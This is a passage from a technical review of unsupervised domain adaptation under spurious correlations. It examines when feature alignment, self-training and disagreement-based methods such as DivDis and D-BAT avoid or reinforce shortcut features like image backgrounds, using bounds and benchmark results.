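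Zhao and colleagues also prove a different upper bound, which replaces λ with a measure of how far the labelling rules of the two domains differ. This term is zero under covariate shift, so a low source error and matching distributions of the original inputs are enough for a low target error. Matching the distributions of a representation may not be enough, because covariate shift may no longer hold there, and in this example it does not.

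### Different class shares make perfect alignment costly

If the class shares differ between domains, perfect alignment guarantees errors. Suppose half the source birds and 90% of the target birds are waterbirds. Perfect alignment gives the representations the same distribution in both domains, so a classifier that uses them predicts "waterbird" equally often in both. A classifier with no source errors therefore predicts "waterbird" for half the photographs in each domain and misclassifies at least 40% of the target photographs. More generally, with two classes, the source and target error rates sum to at least the difference in class shares between the domains.

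Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between class shares − distance between representations)²,

provided that the first distance is at least as large as the second. For class shares of 50% and 90% and perfect alignment, this gives about 0.07. The direct count above gives 0.4, so the general formula is quite loose here. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the bound to any number of classes. They also extend it to CDAN, a variant of DANN whose discriminator sees the classifier's predictions together with the representation.

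Neither bound accounts for the perfect correlation between background and label in the source data. Equal class shares remove one cause of failure, but alignment can still fail. When both domains have equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, the distance between class shares and the lower bound are both 0, yet an aligned background representation leads to a target error of 1/2. Zhao and colleagues note the same gap in their own shifting example, where the bound is 0 and the joint error is 1.

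Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to adapt between digit datasets with different class proportions. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for about the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. They saw the same pattern with artificially unbalanced data. Stopping training at the peak would help, but a developer cannot find the peak without target labels.

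### What aligning each class separately would need

One improvement is to align source waterbirds with target waterbirds, and source landbirds with target landbirds. The aim is a condition that Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalised label shift, in which the representation of each class has the same distribution in both domains. They prove that if this condition holds, the source and target errors of any classifier on that representation sum to at most twice its error on the worst source class. A classifier that fits the source would then also work on the target.

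In world 1, this condition distinguishes the two features. A bird-only representation satisfies it, but a background-only representation violates it because source waterbirds are always on water and half the target waterbirds are on land. However, checking the condition requires knowing which target photographs show waterbirds, and those labels are missing.

The classifier's own predictions cannot replace the missing target labels. If the classifier relies on the background, it labels every target photograph with water as a waterbird. The background representation then appears perfectly aligned within each class, because all the predicted waterbirds are on water and all the predicted landbirds are on land, as in the source. CDAN has the same problem, because the predictions it gives to the discriminator also come from the background. Training on predicted labels can help under other assumptions,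 but it cannot verify that the representation is aligned within the true classes.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues try to avoid labelling individual target examples by estimating only how common each class is. They compute a weight for each class, meaning its target share divided by its source share, and align the target with a reweighted source. The weights w come from

w = C⁻¹μ,

where C is a table of how often the classifier gives each prediction to each true class in the source, and μ contains the shares of its predictions in the target. The formula is valid if generalised label shift already holds and C is invertible.

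The target with 90% water backgrounds and balanced birds shows why that condition matters. A classifier that uses the background makes no errors on the source, so C has 1/2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. It predicts "waterbird" for 90% of the target, which gives weights of 1.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds. The reweighted source has 90% waterbirds, all on water, so its backgrounds match the target's and the divergence of the background representation falls from 0.4 to 0. A classifier that uses the bird gives both classes a weight of 1, and the divergence of its representation is also 0.

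The correction has therefore removed the only evidence that favoured the bird. If the target instead has 90% waterbirds and balanced backgrounds, the correction removes the evidence that wrongly favoured the background. With estimated weights, alignment no longer relies on fixed class shares, but when background and label are perfectly correlated in the source, it again favours neither the bird nor the background.

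Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment implies generalised label shift if the representation puts each class in its own region and that region is the same in both domains. A representation based on the background separates the classes in the source but not in the target, and detecting this difference requires target labels. On benchmarks where class shares differed greatly between source and target, their modified versions of DANN, CDAN and a related method did much better than the originals, so the weights are useful when the underlying condition is plausible.

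A related problem occurs when only one group is missing from the source. Ying and colleagues warn that DANN and similar methods can then align the missing group with one that is present. They call this collapse. When the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label, the source has only two groups, so perfect alignment must match every conflict case to one of them.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

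*Interventional Domain Adaptation* (Wen, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) tested DANN on photographs of office objects that the researchers had coloured. They divided 31 kinds of object into two classes. In the source, one class was usually red and the other usually green. Target objects had one of four colours at random. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between colour and class in the source, DANN's accuracy fell by 27.9%.

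Their explanation is that the domains differed largely in colour, so the encoder could align them by mapping the four target colours onto the two source colours. That would satisfy both parts of the objective but leave the classifier dependent on colour. But the 27.9% figure compares DANN only with itself at a weaker correlation, so it does not show whether alignment was better or worse than ERM.

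Wen and colleagues also estimated the joint error λ on the ordinary, uncoloured photographs by training a classifier on the finished representation with labels from both domains. λ was higher for DANN's representation than for one trained without alignment, as the theory allows. Yet in their main comparison on these photographs, DANN raised target accuracy from 61.6% to 73.0% when adapting from product pictures to webcam pictures. When no shortcut dominates, the benefit of a smaller divergence can outweigh a rise in λ.

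A test by Li and colleagues does have a complete correlation. They attached the correct label, as a short code, to each source picture of clothing. The target pictures were upside down and had either random codes or codes that always indicated the next class in the list. The codes had the same distribution in both domains, so a discriminator looking at them alone could not distinguish source from target. Target accuracies were:

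| Method | No code | Code always wrong | Random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 20.0% | 11.7% | 13.8% |
| DANN | 63.7% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66.9% | 66.8% | 61.6% |

The codes reduced DANN's accuracy by six to ten percentage points, but it remained far above that of source-only training. A classifier that followed the wrong codes would have scored 0%, so DANN must have relied mainly on the clothing, which shows that alignment does not always make a classifier rely on the shortcut.

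DANN's advantage over source-only training was already 44 points without the codes, so most of it has little to do with them. Alignment helped the network handle upside-down pictures, which the two-world proof does not rule out. The proof still limits the result on the codes. When the codes are always wrong, every target picture is a conflict case, so a network with 42% error when the label is the clothing would have at least 58% error if the label were the code.

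Li and colleagues' own method did better by making the shared representation keep as much of the information needed to reconstruct the input as possible. When features predict the source labels equally well, this favours those that take up more of the image. In their test that was the clothing, because the code was tiny. In bird photographs it is usually the background, so the method could favour the wrong feature.

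### Results on birds and faces

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested many adaptation methods on the original Waterbirds and CelebA data. They used three of the four groups as the source and the smallest group as the target. For Waterbirds, the target was waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled photographs for training and 642 for testing. For CelebA, it was blond men. Target accuracies included:

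| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 48.4 ± 0.9% | 35.5 ± 0.6% |
| DANN | 35.8 ± 4.5% | 23.5 ± 2.1% |
| CDAN | 46.2 ± 1.8% | 24.6 ± 1.5% |
| MMD with several kernels | 45.1 ± 1.2% | 27.7 ± 2.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9 ± 2.9% | 31.7 ± 1.9% |
| Group DRO, source only | 61.4 ± 2.7% | 63.0 ± 2.6% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3 ± 2.1% | 85.0 ± 4.1% |

Of the nine standard adaptation methods in the full comparison, five did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and all nine did worse on CelebA. Generally faulty implementations don't explain these results, because several of the same methods worked well when Kim and colleagues used them to adapt between collections of handwritten digits. With 100 unlabelled target images per class, for example, CORAL raised accuracy from 63.4% to 90.4% on one pair of collections.

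But these results are only indirect evidence about complete correlation, because the Waterbirds source still contained 184 landbirds on water. A classifier that followed the background would therefore misclassify 3.9% of the source photographs. Group DRO, which uses no target data, could give those photographs more weight, and it outperformed every standard adaptation method on both datasets.

The target also contained only waterbirds, which made up 1,057 of the 4,739 source photographs, or 22.3%. A classifier with zero source error and perfect alignment would predict "waterbird" for 22.3% of the target, so its accuracy would be 22.3%, lower than any score in the table. The experiment combines a spurious background with an extreme change in class shares and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, very few target examples, so it does not show how much of the damage each one caused.

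The 87.3% achieved by the paper's own method should be interpreted with similar care. Despite the paper's title, each experiment had a single source. The ten "sources" were random subsamples of it, each a fifth of its size. They differed only by chance, so they could not reveal which correlations change between settings, whereas photographs from different archives might. The method trains a classifier on each subsample, combines the classifiers' predictions on the target, and trains a final classifier to do well under the least favourable combination.

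Kim and colleagues tuned all the methods on ten labelled target examples per class. Their method still reached 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA when they tuned it without target labels, so tuning explains only part of its advantage. However, these scores cover only the target group, and a classifier that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on Waterbirds. Measuring accuracy on landbirds would show how much of the gain there came from telling waterbirds and landbirds apart.

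If bird type and background were perfectly correlated, every random subsample would contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. All ten classifiers could then rely on the background alone, in which case any combination of them would too.

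## When self-training on target data helps and when it repeats the error

Alignment uses target photographs only to compare their distribution with the source's. In self-training, a model trained on source data labels the target photographs and then trains on those labels. If enough of the labels are right, this can remove the model's reliance on the background. But a model that already classifies by background mislabels every photograph whose background conflicts with its true class, and training on those labels reinforces the error.

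### How a model trains on its own answers

The simplest version is pseudo-labelling:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Run it on the target inputs and record the class it predicts for each one, called the pseudo-label.
3. Discard the inputs on which its confidence is below some threshold.
4. Train on the rest as if the pseudo-labels were true, and repeat from step 2.

Entropy minimisation does much the same without explicit labels. With two classes, the model computes a score z for each input and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The entropy of the prediction, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Reducing the entropy of one prediction moves its score by an amount proportional to

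z × p(1 − p).

This has the same sign as z, so the prediction becomes more confident whether it is right or wrong. Self-training can correct a mistake only because all the photographs share the same weights, so a change that makes many correct predictions more confident can also flip a few wrong ones.

### The bird example from different starting points

Suppose the score is a × bird + b × background, and a positive score means "waterbird". The background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird is +1 for a clear waterbird and −1 for a clear landbird, but a fifth of the birds are hazy and have values of +0.5 or −0.5 instead. The bird and background conflict in half the target photographs. Training minimises the average of e^(−|score|), a stand-in for entropy, while keeping a² + b² = 1.

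Any positive a and b classify every source photograph correctly, because bird and background always agree there. The target results depend on which weight is larger at the start:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Target error before | Weights after | Target error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 10% | 1, 0 | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.8 | 50% | 0, 1 | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 0, 1 | 50% |

In the first row, the model correctly classifies a clear waterbird on land, but with a score of only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Shrinking b makes the model more confident about such photographs, so training shrinks b. The model initially misclassifies a hazy waterbird on land, with a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but this score becomes positive once b falls below half of a.

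In the second row, the background outweighs the bird on every conflict case. The bird now lowers the model's confidence in those cases, so training removes the bird's weight. A model that starts out using only the background doesn't change, because adding a little weight to the bird would raise its confidence on matching photographs and lower it equally on conflict cases.

The two-world proof still holds. If the true label were the background, the training in the first row would raise the error from 40% to 50%.

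The final loss is 0.42 for the bird rule and 0.37 for the background rule, which is lower because no background is hazy. A practitioner can't tell from the loss which starting point they had, and someone who ran self-training several times and kept the most confident model would choose the wrong one.

### When self-training provably removes the shortcut

Chen, Wei, Kumar and Ma prove a general version of the good case in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. In their model, an input has a signal part x₁ and a spurious part x₂, and a linear classifier computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. In the target, the two labels are equally common and x₁ depends on the label. The spurious part is normally distributed around 0 and independent of x₁ and the label. Training starts from the source classifier, takes gradient steps on the same e^(−|score|) loss, and rescales the weights to length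 1 after each step. The paper also shows that pseudo-labelling produces the same weights at every step if it refreshes the labels after each one.

By the theorem, the length of w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With finite data, the number of unlabelled target examples needed grows like 1/ε⁴.

An independent spurious feature only adds noise to the score. Suppose the signal contributes 2 and the noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average loss is then (e⁻³ + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 0.21, and removing the noise lowers it to e⁻² ≈ 0.14. But if the signal contributes 0, the noise reduces the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases reliance on the spurious feature.

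The theorem therefore needs three conditions:

- The source classifier must already give the signal substantial weight, with w₁ at least 1/2 in length.
- The spurious part must contribute little to the score. With the constant that Chen and colleagues suggest, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.17. The bird example succeeds from b = 0.6, well outside this guarantee, but it is a much simpler problem.
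- The starting loss must be low, and the signal must form well-separated groups that are neither too spread out nor too tightly bunched. Otherwise most examples might already be so confident that they exert no pull, while a small uncertain cluster pushes the classifier towards the spurious feature.

In the special case of a one-dimensional, bell-shaped signal, self-training converges to the best possible classifier if the starting classifier's error on the target data is low enough.

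It also matters whether the background is independent of the bird in the target. If only 10% of the target photographs in the bird example are conflict cases, the background still agrees with the bird 90% of the time. Self-training then moves from the perfect bird rule to weights of about 0.81 and 0.59, and misclassifies the hazy conflict cases, which are 2% of the target.

### Faces and coloured digits

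Chen and colleagues tested entropy minimisation on neural networks, with these target accuracies:

| Task | Source training only | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender, with hair colour completely correlated in the source | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, colour tied to the digit with probability 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| The same, with probability 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

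The last two rows show how abruptly the result can change. At 0.97, the network had 98% accuracy on source test images, so testing on source data would not have revealed the problem. Its initial accuracy on the target was far above the roughly 10% that a classifier using only colour would have scored, but still too low for self-training to help.

The two-class digits show how the gains arise. Self-training corrected the predictions for 349 of the 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. For more than 90% of the images, the scores changed as the theory predicts, varying less with colour.

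The face experiment is a weaker counterexample to the pessimism about complete correlation than it seems, because the network must have used features of the face other than hair colour from the beginning. The source contained only 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond. A classifier that had learned only hair colour would have called nearly every blond woman in the target a man and every dark-haired man a woman, so it could not have reached 81% accuracy there. The network's accuracy on the source was only 94%, which suggests that hair colour was not an especially easy cue for it.

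The target was also unusually helpful because it kept the original collection's pattern, in which blond men are very rare. The source had reversed that association between blond hair and women, so the target contained a great many conflict cases. The experiment shows that self-training can work under complete correlation when ERM happens to learn enough of the core feature.

### Why complete correlation makes a bad start likely

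Usually the source-trained model will rely on the background. Simplicity bias tends to favour it, and under complete correlation, relying on it causes no errors on the source data. ERM's 7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC is close to what a model would get by using the background alone.

Keeping only confident pseudo-labels gives little protection against errors and can concentrate them. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) sorted predictions on the original Waterbirds by entropy and found that, within the worst-performing group, the most confident quarter had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of extremely confident predictions showed that the network focused mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

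That paper concerns test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabelled test inputs as they arrive, without access to the source data. The standard method, Tent, minimises entropy. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared it with newer methods on two datasets with spurious features:

| Method | Coloured digits, average | Coloured digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
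|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5% | 20.1% | 81.8% | 62.9% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 9.0% | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 72.0% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 68.8% | 88.4% | 72.5% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by eight points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have thought it worked. Worst-group accuracy was 62.9% before adaptation, far above the 7% seen when the spurious feature perfectly predicts the label in the source data.

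DeYO, the method from the 2024 paper, does better by assuming that the core feature is the object's shape. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape but keeps local textures. It then trains only on confident predictions that become much weaker after shuffling, because these presumably depended on shape. DualTTA, the method of Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, also tests whether predictions change when the image's style does, such as its colour or contrast. If shuffling barely affects a prediction but a style change weakens it, the prediction is probably wrong, so DualTTA raises its entropy.

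Neither comparison tested Waterbirds with a background that perfectly predicts the label. Shuffled water probably still looks like water, so shuffling a photograph would probably barely change the prediction of a network that uses only the background. DeYO would then select few photographs for training, and DualTTA could lower the network's confidence in its mistakes without training it to recognise birds.

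Entropy minimisation is still a reasonable tool for other kinds of shift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that Tent gave the largest average benefit of three methods on photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, particularly under the worst conditions. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes helpful from harmful cases by measuring whether the gradient of the entropy points in a similar direction to the gradient of the true loss. The gradients aligned on standard collections of damaged images. When the images were ordered so that neighbouring ones were strongly related, the alignment eventually became negative, and Tent lowered accuracy by 12.65%. A confident background classifier has the same problem on conflict cases, where lower entropy means a higher true loss. However, this check requires target labels to compute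 the true loss.

### Several models, or a stronger one

Low entropy leaves a lot undetermined even without a planted shortcut. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Their remedy adapts several copies of the model, pushes them apart during training and combines their predictions, which improved accuracy by between 1 and 4% in their tests. If every copy starts from the same background classifier, though, combining them may only average several versions of one mistake. (Daniels and colleagues also use pseudo-labels, but to train classifiers that disagree on the target.)

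Another approach is to train a stronger pretrained model (the student) on pseudo-labels from a weaker one (the teacher). Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that the student usually gains most over its teacher when conflict cases are about equally common in the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. In one of their four image collections, the original training data had no conflict cases. For teachers trained on the original, unbalanced data, the student's gain shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

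This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' advice to self-train on large, diverse datasets. A likely reason is that the teacher here is fixed, so more conflict cases mean more wrong labels to copy. In Chen and colleagues' successful cases, the labels improve during training.

Liu, Dong and Lei retrained the student on its most confident predictions, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a pseudo-label less. This raised average accuracy on Waterbirds by a relative 7%. But when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the confident subset tended to exclude conflict cases. Excluding them avoids bad labels, but it also removes the photographs from which the student could learn to tell the bird from the background.

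### ICON and the cluster assumption

Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023), in *Make the U in UDA Matter*, try to avoid inheriting the source model's mistakes by grouping the target inputs without using source labels. Their method, ICON, has two heads on a shared network, one for classes and one for clusters:

1. The cluster head sorts target inputs into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. The class head learns to give two source inputs similar predictions if they have the same label, and different predictions otherwise.
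3. It also learns to give two target inputs similar predictions if they are in the same cluster, and different predictions otherwise.
4. A further penalty keeps the losses from steps 2 and 3 close together, so that training cannot satisfy one domain at the expense of the other.

ICON can also include ordinary pseudo-labelling. In the bird example, the bird rule and the background rule both satisfy step 2. If the clusters follow the bird, they put waterbirds on different backgrounds together. The background rule then fails step 3 because it separates those waterbirds, so only the bird rule fits both domains.

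If the clusters follow the background instead, the same procedure selects the background rule. The procedure therefore needs clusters that separate the classes in the target. Yue and colleagues state this as an assumption and illustrate its failure with digits whose colour varies more than their shape. They rely on pretraining and altered copies of the images to make the right clusters more likely. Clustering by background is a real concern with bird photographs, because the background covers most of the image.

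They also assume that only the core feature fits both the source labels and the target clusters. If every target photograph is a conflict case, the target data has two obvious clusters, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background both separate these clusters perfectly, but they assign opposite labels. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that no method can choose between the two rules without further knowledge, and recommend collecting more varied target data. Adding waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would resolve this ambiguity, but the photographs could still cluster by background.

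ICON did well on standard adaptation benchmarks. When adapting from synthetic images to real photographs, it reached 87.4%, compared with 76.6% for the pseudo-labelling method it builds on. The result fell to 78.6% with twice as many clusters as classes and to 76.2% with half as many. On the same task, a competing self-training method misclassified most knives as skateboards. In the synthetic source, the shape of the blade or board was enough to tell the two apart, but real knives often had board-like parts or backgrounds.

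The domains in these benchmarks differ naturally, without a planted perfect correlation, so we can't tell from them how often clusters would follow the core feature in the bird problem. A practitioner can check which feature the clusters follow by looking at a few dozen photographs from each. If one cluster is full of lake photographs with every kind of bird in them, ICON will learn to recognise lakes.

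## Training several classifiers that disagree on target data

Self-training and clustering each produce a single classifier, which will be the wrong one if the starting model or the clusters follow the background. Another group of methods trains one classifier for each rule that fits the source labels, and someone with more information chooses between them later, so the methods don't have to find the right rule from unlabelled data.

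The two-world proof does not rule out training several classifiers, because it limits only single classifiers. A pair made up of the bird rule and the background rule includes a perfect classifier for each world. The proof applies again when someone has to pick one of them, so that choice still requires target labels or other knowledge, though much less of either than teaching a network to recognise birds.

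Training the same network several times does not produce one classifier that uses the bird and another that uses the background, because each copy learns the same easy feature. Training has to encourage the classifiers to disagree. Target photographs are well suited to this, because the two classifiers must give different answers on a duck in a forest.

### Three ways to penalise agreement

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is the method of Lee and colleagues. It puts two or more heads (output layers) on one shared network and minimises

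source loss of all heads + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × class-share penalty.

The first term makes every head fit the source labels. The mutual information measures how much one head's prediction on a target photograph reveals about another's. For two heads it is

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the share of target photographs to which the first head gives class a and the second gives class b. It is 0 if the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

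Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head can disagree with another on every photograph by reversing its answers, while still using only the background. The third term keeps each head's class shares near preset values, such as those of the source, because a head that labels every target photograph a landbird would have zero mutual information with any other head. In a test on points in a plane, both heads first learned much the same boundary as ERM. After about 100 steps, the mutual information began to fall and their boundaries diverged.

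Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalise agreement directly. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), trains a first model by ERM and freezes it. It then trains a second model on the source labels plus α times the average, over unlabelled photographs, of

−ln [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)].

p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and the other terms are defined the same way. The bracket is the chance that the two models give different answers if each draws a class at random from its own probabilities. D-BAT trains one model at a time because training both together was unstable.

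ACE, or Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, is the method of Daniels and colleagues. It asks for disagreement on only some of the target photographs, and the user has to supply a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, each training step works like this:

1. For every target photograph in the batch, multiply the first head's probability of "landbird" by the second head's probability of "waterbird". Do the same with the classes swapped.
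2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, pick the k photographs with the highest product, where k is the batch size times the assumed minimum share of that kind.
3. Train both heads on the chosen photographs as if the disagreeing answers were the true labels, and ignore the rest of the target batch.

With a batch of 64 and an assumed minimum of 0.5, ACE picks 16 photographs of each kind. The minimum starts at 0 and rises during training, so the heads begin with the few photographs on which they already differ most. If one kind of conflict case is much rarer than the other, a variant of ACE ranks both kinds in a single list, so that most of the photographs it picks can be of the common kind.

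ACE is a form of self-training on pairs of labels, and it amplifies any small initial differences between the heads. Two of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which created HappyFaces and partly funded the research. The paper describes the method as patent pending.

### What the losses favour at different mix rates

Each penalty builds in an assumption about how often the two rules disagree on the target. Suppose one head has learned the bird rule and the other the background rule, and each predicts both classes equally often. If they disagree on a share r of the target, their mutual information is

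I = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The next table gives each target penalty for this correct pair. For D-BAT and ACE, both heads are 99% sure of every answer, and the two kinds of conflict case are equally common. The penalties have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Mix rate r | DivDis (mutual information) | D-BAT | ACE, assumed minimum 0.1 | ACE, assumed minimum 0.5 |
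|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When r = 1/2, the correct pair of heads has the lowest possible mutual information. When r = 0.1, its mutual information is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a wrong pair can have less. For example, suppose 10 of 100 target photographs are conflict cases. If two heads disagree on those 10 and on 40 of the 90 matching photographs, their mutual information can fall to 0, even though one head must be wrong on each of the 40.

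The D-BAT penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every example, so the correct pair minimises it only at r = 1. For ACE, the correct pair has the lowest loss as long as the assumed minimum does not exceed the true rate for either kind of conflict case. If the user assumes 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, ACE picks 50 of every 100 photographs, and at least 40 of the 50 are matching ones. Training gives one of the heads a false label on each of those matching photographs.

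Daniels and colleagues prove all three conditions. They also point out that such a condition is necessary but not sufficient, since plain ERM, which has no target penalty, meets it trivially. Assuming a minimum far below the true rate causes a milder version of this problem, because many wrong pairs then also reach the lowest loss.

DivDis works best when the mix rate equals the rate at which two independent heads with the same class shares would disagree. That rate is 1/2 only if each head's classes are balanced. In the face dataset that pairs hair colour with gender, the class shares change as Daniels and colleagues vary the mix rate, and the hair colour and gender rules are independent at a mix rate of about 0.75.

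Lee and colleagues, who proposed DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues, who proposed D-BAT, criticise each other's penalties, and each criticism is right for some mix rates. Pagliardini and colleagues consider mutual information the wrong measure in theory. They tested it on a version of the quadrant example in which every target point is a conflict case. The two correct rules then always give opposite answers, which is as far from independent as possible, and minimising mutual information selects a diagonal boundary that is wrong on half the target points. But in the test that Lee and colleagues describe, the target covers all four quadrants, so the mix rate is 1/2 and the correct rules are independent.

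### Source labels limit the damage

These conditions concern only the target penalty, but the classifiers must also fit the source labels, which counteracts the penalty. In the four-cell example, this effect is strong enough to keep D-BAT from failing.

Suppose the first model is certain of the background rule, and the second gives probability q to the correct label of a matching photograph. Its source loss is −ln q. The matching photographs add −α(1 − r) ln(1 − q) to its target penalty. The sum is smallest at

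q = 1 / (1 + α(1 − r)).

With α = 1 and r = 0.1, q is about 0.53, so the second model still classifies matching photographs correctly, but with little confidence. Nothing opposes the penalty on conflict cases, so the model moves towards complete disagreement with the background rule, which means following the bird rule. A smaller α gives the same classifications with more confidence. DivDis has a similar solution at r = 0.1. If one head follows the background rule with certainty, the other can reach zero mutual information with it by following the bird with certainty on conflict cases and assigning 56% probability to the correct label on matching photographs.

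Both calculations assume that a model gives the same output to a duck on a lake in either dataset. A real network may instead detect that target photographs come from a different camera. It can then follow the labels on source photographs and disagree with the other classifiers on target ones without learning a second feature. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as the main limitation of D-BAT, which fails if telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a second feature. They found that larger networks needed a smaller α, presumably because such networks can distinguish the datasets more easily. The best values ranged from 1 to one millionth.

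### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with two heads on their complete-correlation tasks, using 16 target labels to choose between the heads.

| Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 87.6 ± 1.4% | 82.4 ± 1.9% |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth and lipstick | 90.8 ± 0.4% | 85.6 ± 1.1% |
| CelebA-CC, attractiveness and smiling | 79.5 ± 0.2% | 68.5 ± 1.7% |
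| CelebA-CC, wavy hair and high cheekbones | 80.6 ± 0.4% | 67.1 ± 1.9% |
| CelebA-CC, heavy makeup and big lips | 84.8 ± 0.4% | 73.5 ± 2.6% |
| MultiNLI-CC, three labels | 79.9 ± 1.2% | 71.5 ± 2.5% |

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, while neither ERM nor the reweighting methods reached 50%. That is not far below the 91.4% that group DRO achieved on the original dataset with 240 labelled conflict cases. The class-share penalty helps a little, since DivDis reached 77.5% without it. Any outside knowledge the penalty adds about how common waterbirds are seems to matter little, because worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds stayed near 80% even when the preset share was as low as 0.1.

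The exception is wavy hair, where DivDis had lower worst-group accuracy than both ERM (71.9%) and group DRO (83.7%). ERM was already using the hair, so the second head could add little, and training the heads to disagree may have made a good classifier worse.

The 16 labels are not the main reason for the high scores. When Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary ensemble of two classifiers on Waterbirds-CC and used the same selection step, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%. The selection step can help only if at least one classifier has learned to recognise birds.

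Lee and colleagues also varied the source data for the paired digits and vehicles, from completely correlated to the same mixture as the target. With a complete correlation, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on the vehicles, while ERM, JTT and group DRO stayed at chance. The gap narrowed as they added conflict cases to the source, and all four methods were about equally accurate when the source mixture matched the target.

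D-BAT has similar results on constructed images. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried it with unlabelled images from outside the target data, such as digits paired with frogs and cats when the task was to recognise cars and trucks.

| Task | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled target images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, with colour as the shortcut | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
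| Clothes, with a digit as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles, with a digit as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The last entry for digit shape comes from an easier version with five classes instead of ten, where ERM scored 27.1%. In the clothes task, digits and clothes occur independently in the target, so the mix rate is 1/2. D-BAT still reached 94.8%, which supports the calculation above that it can work at mix rates where its penalty alone would favour a wrong pair.

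On natural data, the correlation is rarely complete, so the evidence is less direct. The largest test is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours at a hospital absent from the source data. Lee and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy for DivDis, compared with 68.4% and 77.9% for the alignment methods DANN and CORAL, and 86.7% for Noisy Student, a self-training method. D-BAT reached 93.1% using unlabelled images from the test hospital, and the ERM baseline in the same experiments scored 80.3%, more than either alignment method. No known feature predicts every source label in Camelyon17, so these results show that disagreement training can handle an ordinary change of hospital but are only weak evidence about perfect shortcuts.

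In the chest X-ray experiment, which is closer to the subject, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for pneumothorax cases without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for cases with one. This small gain required a favourable set-up, in which Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain. A hospital could do that only if someone had already recorded which X-rays showed drains.

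### Changing the share of conflict cases

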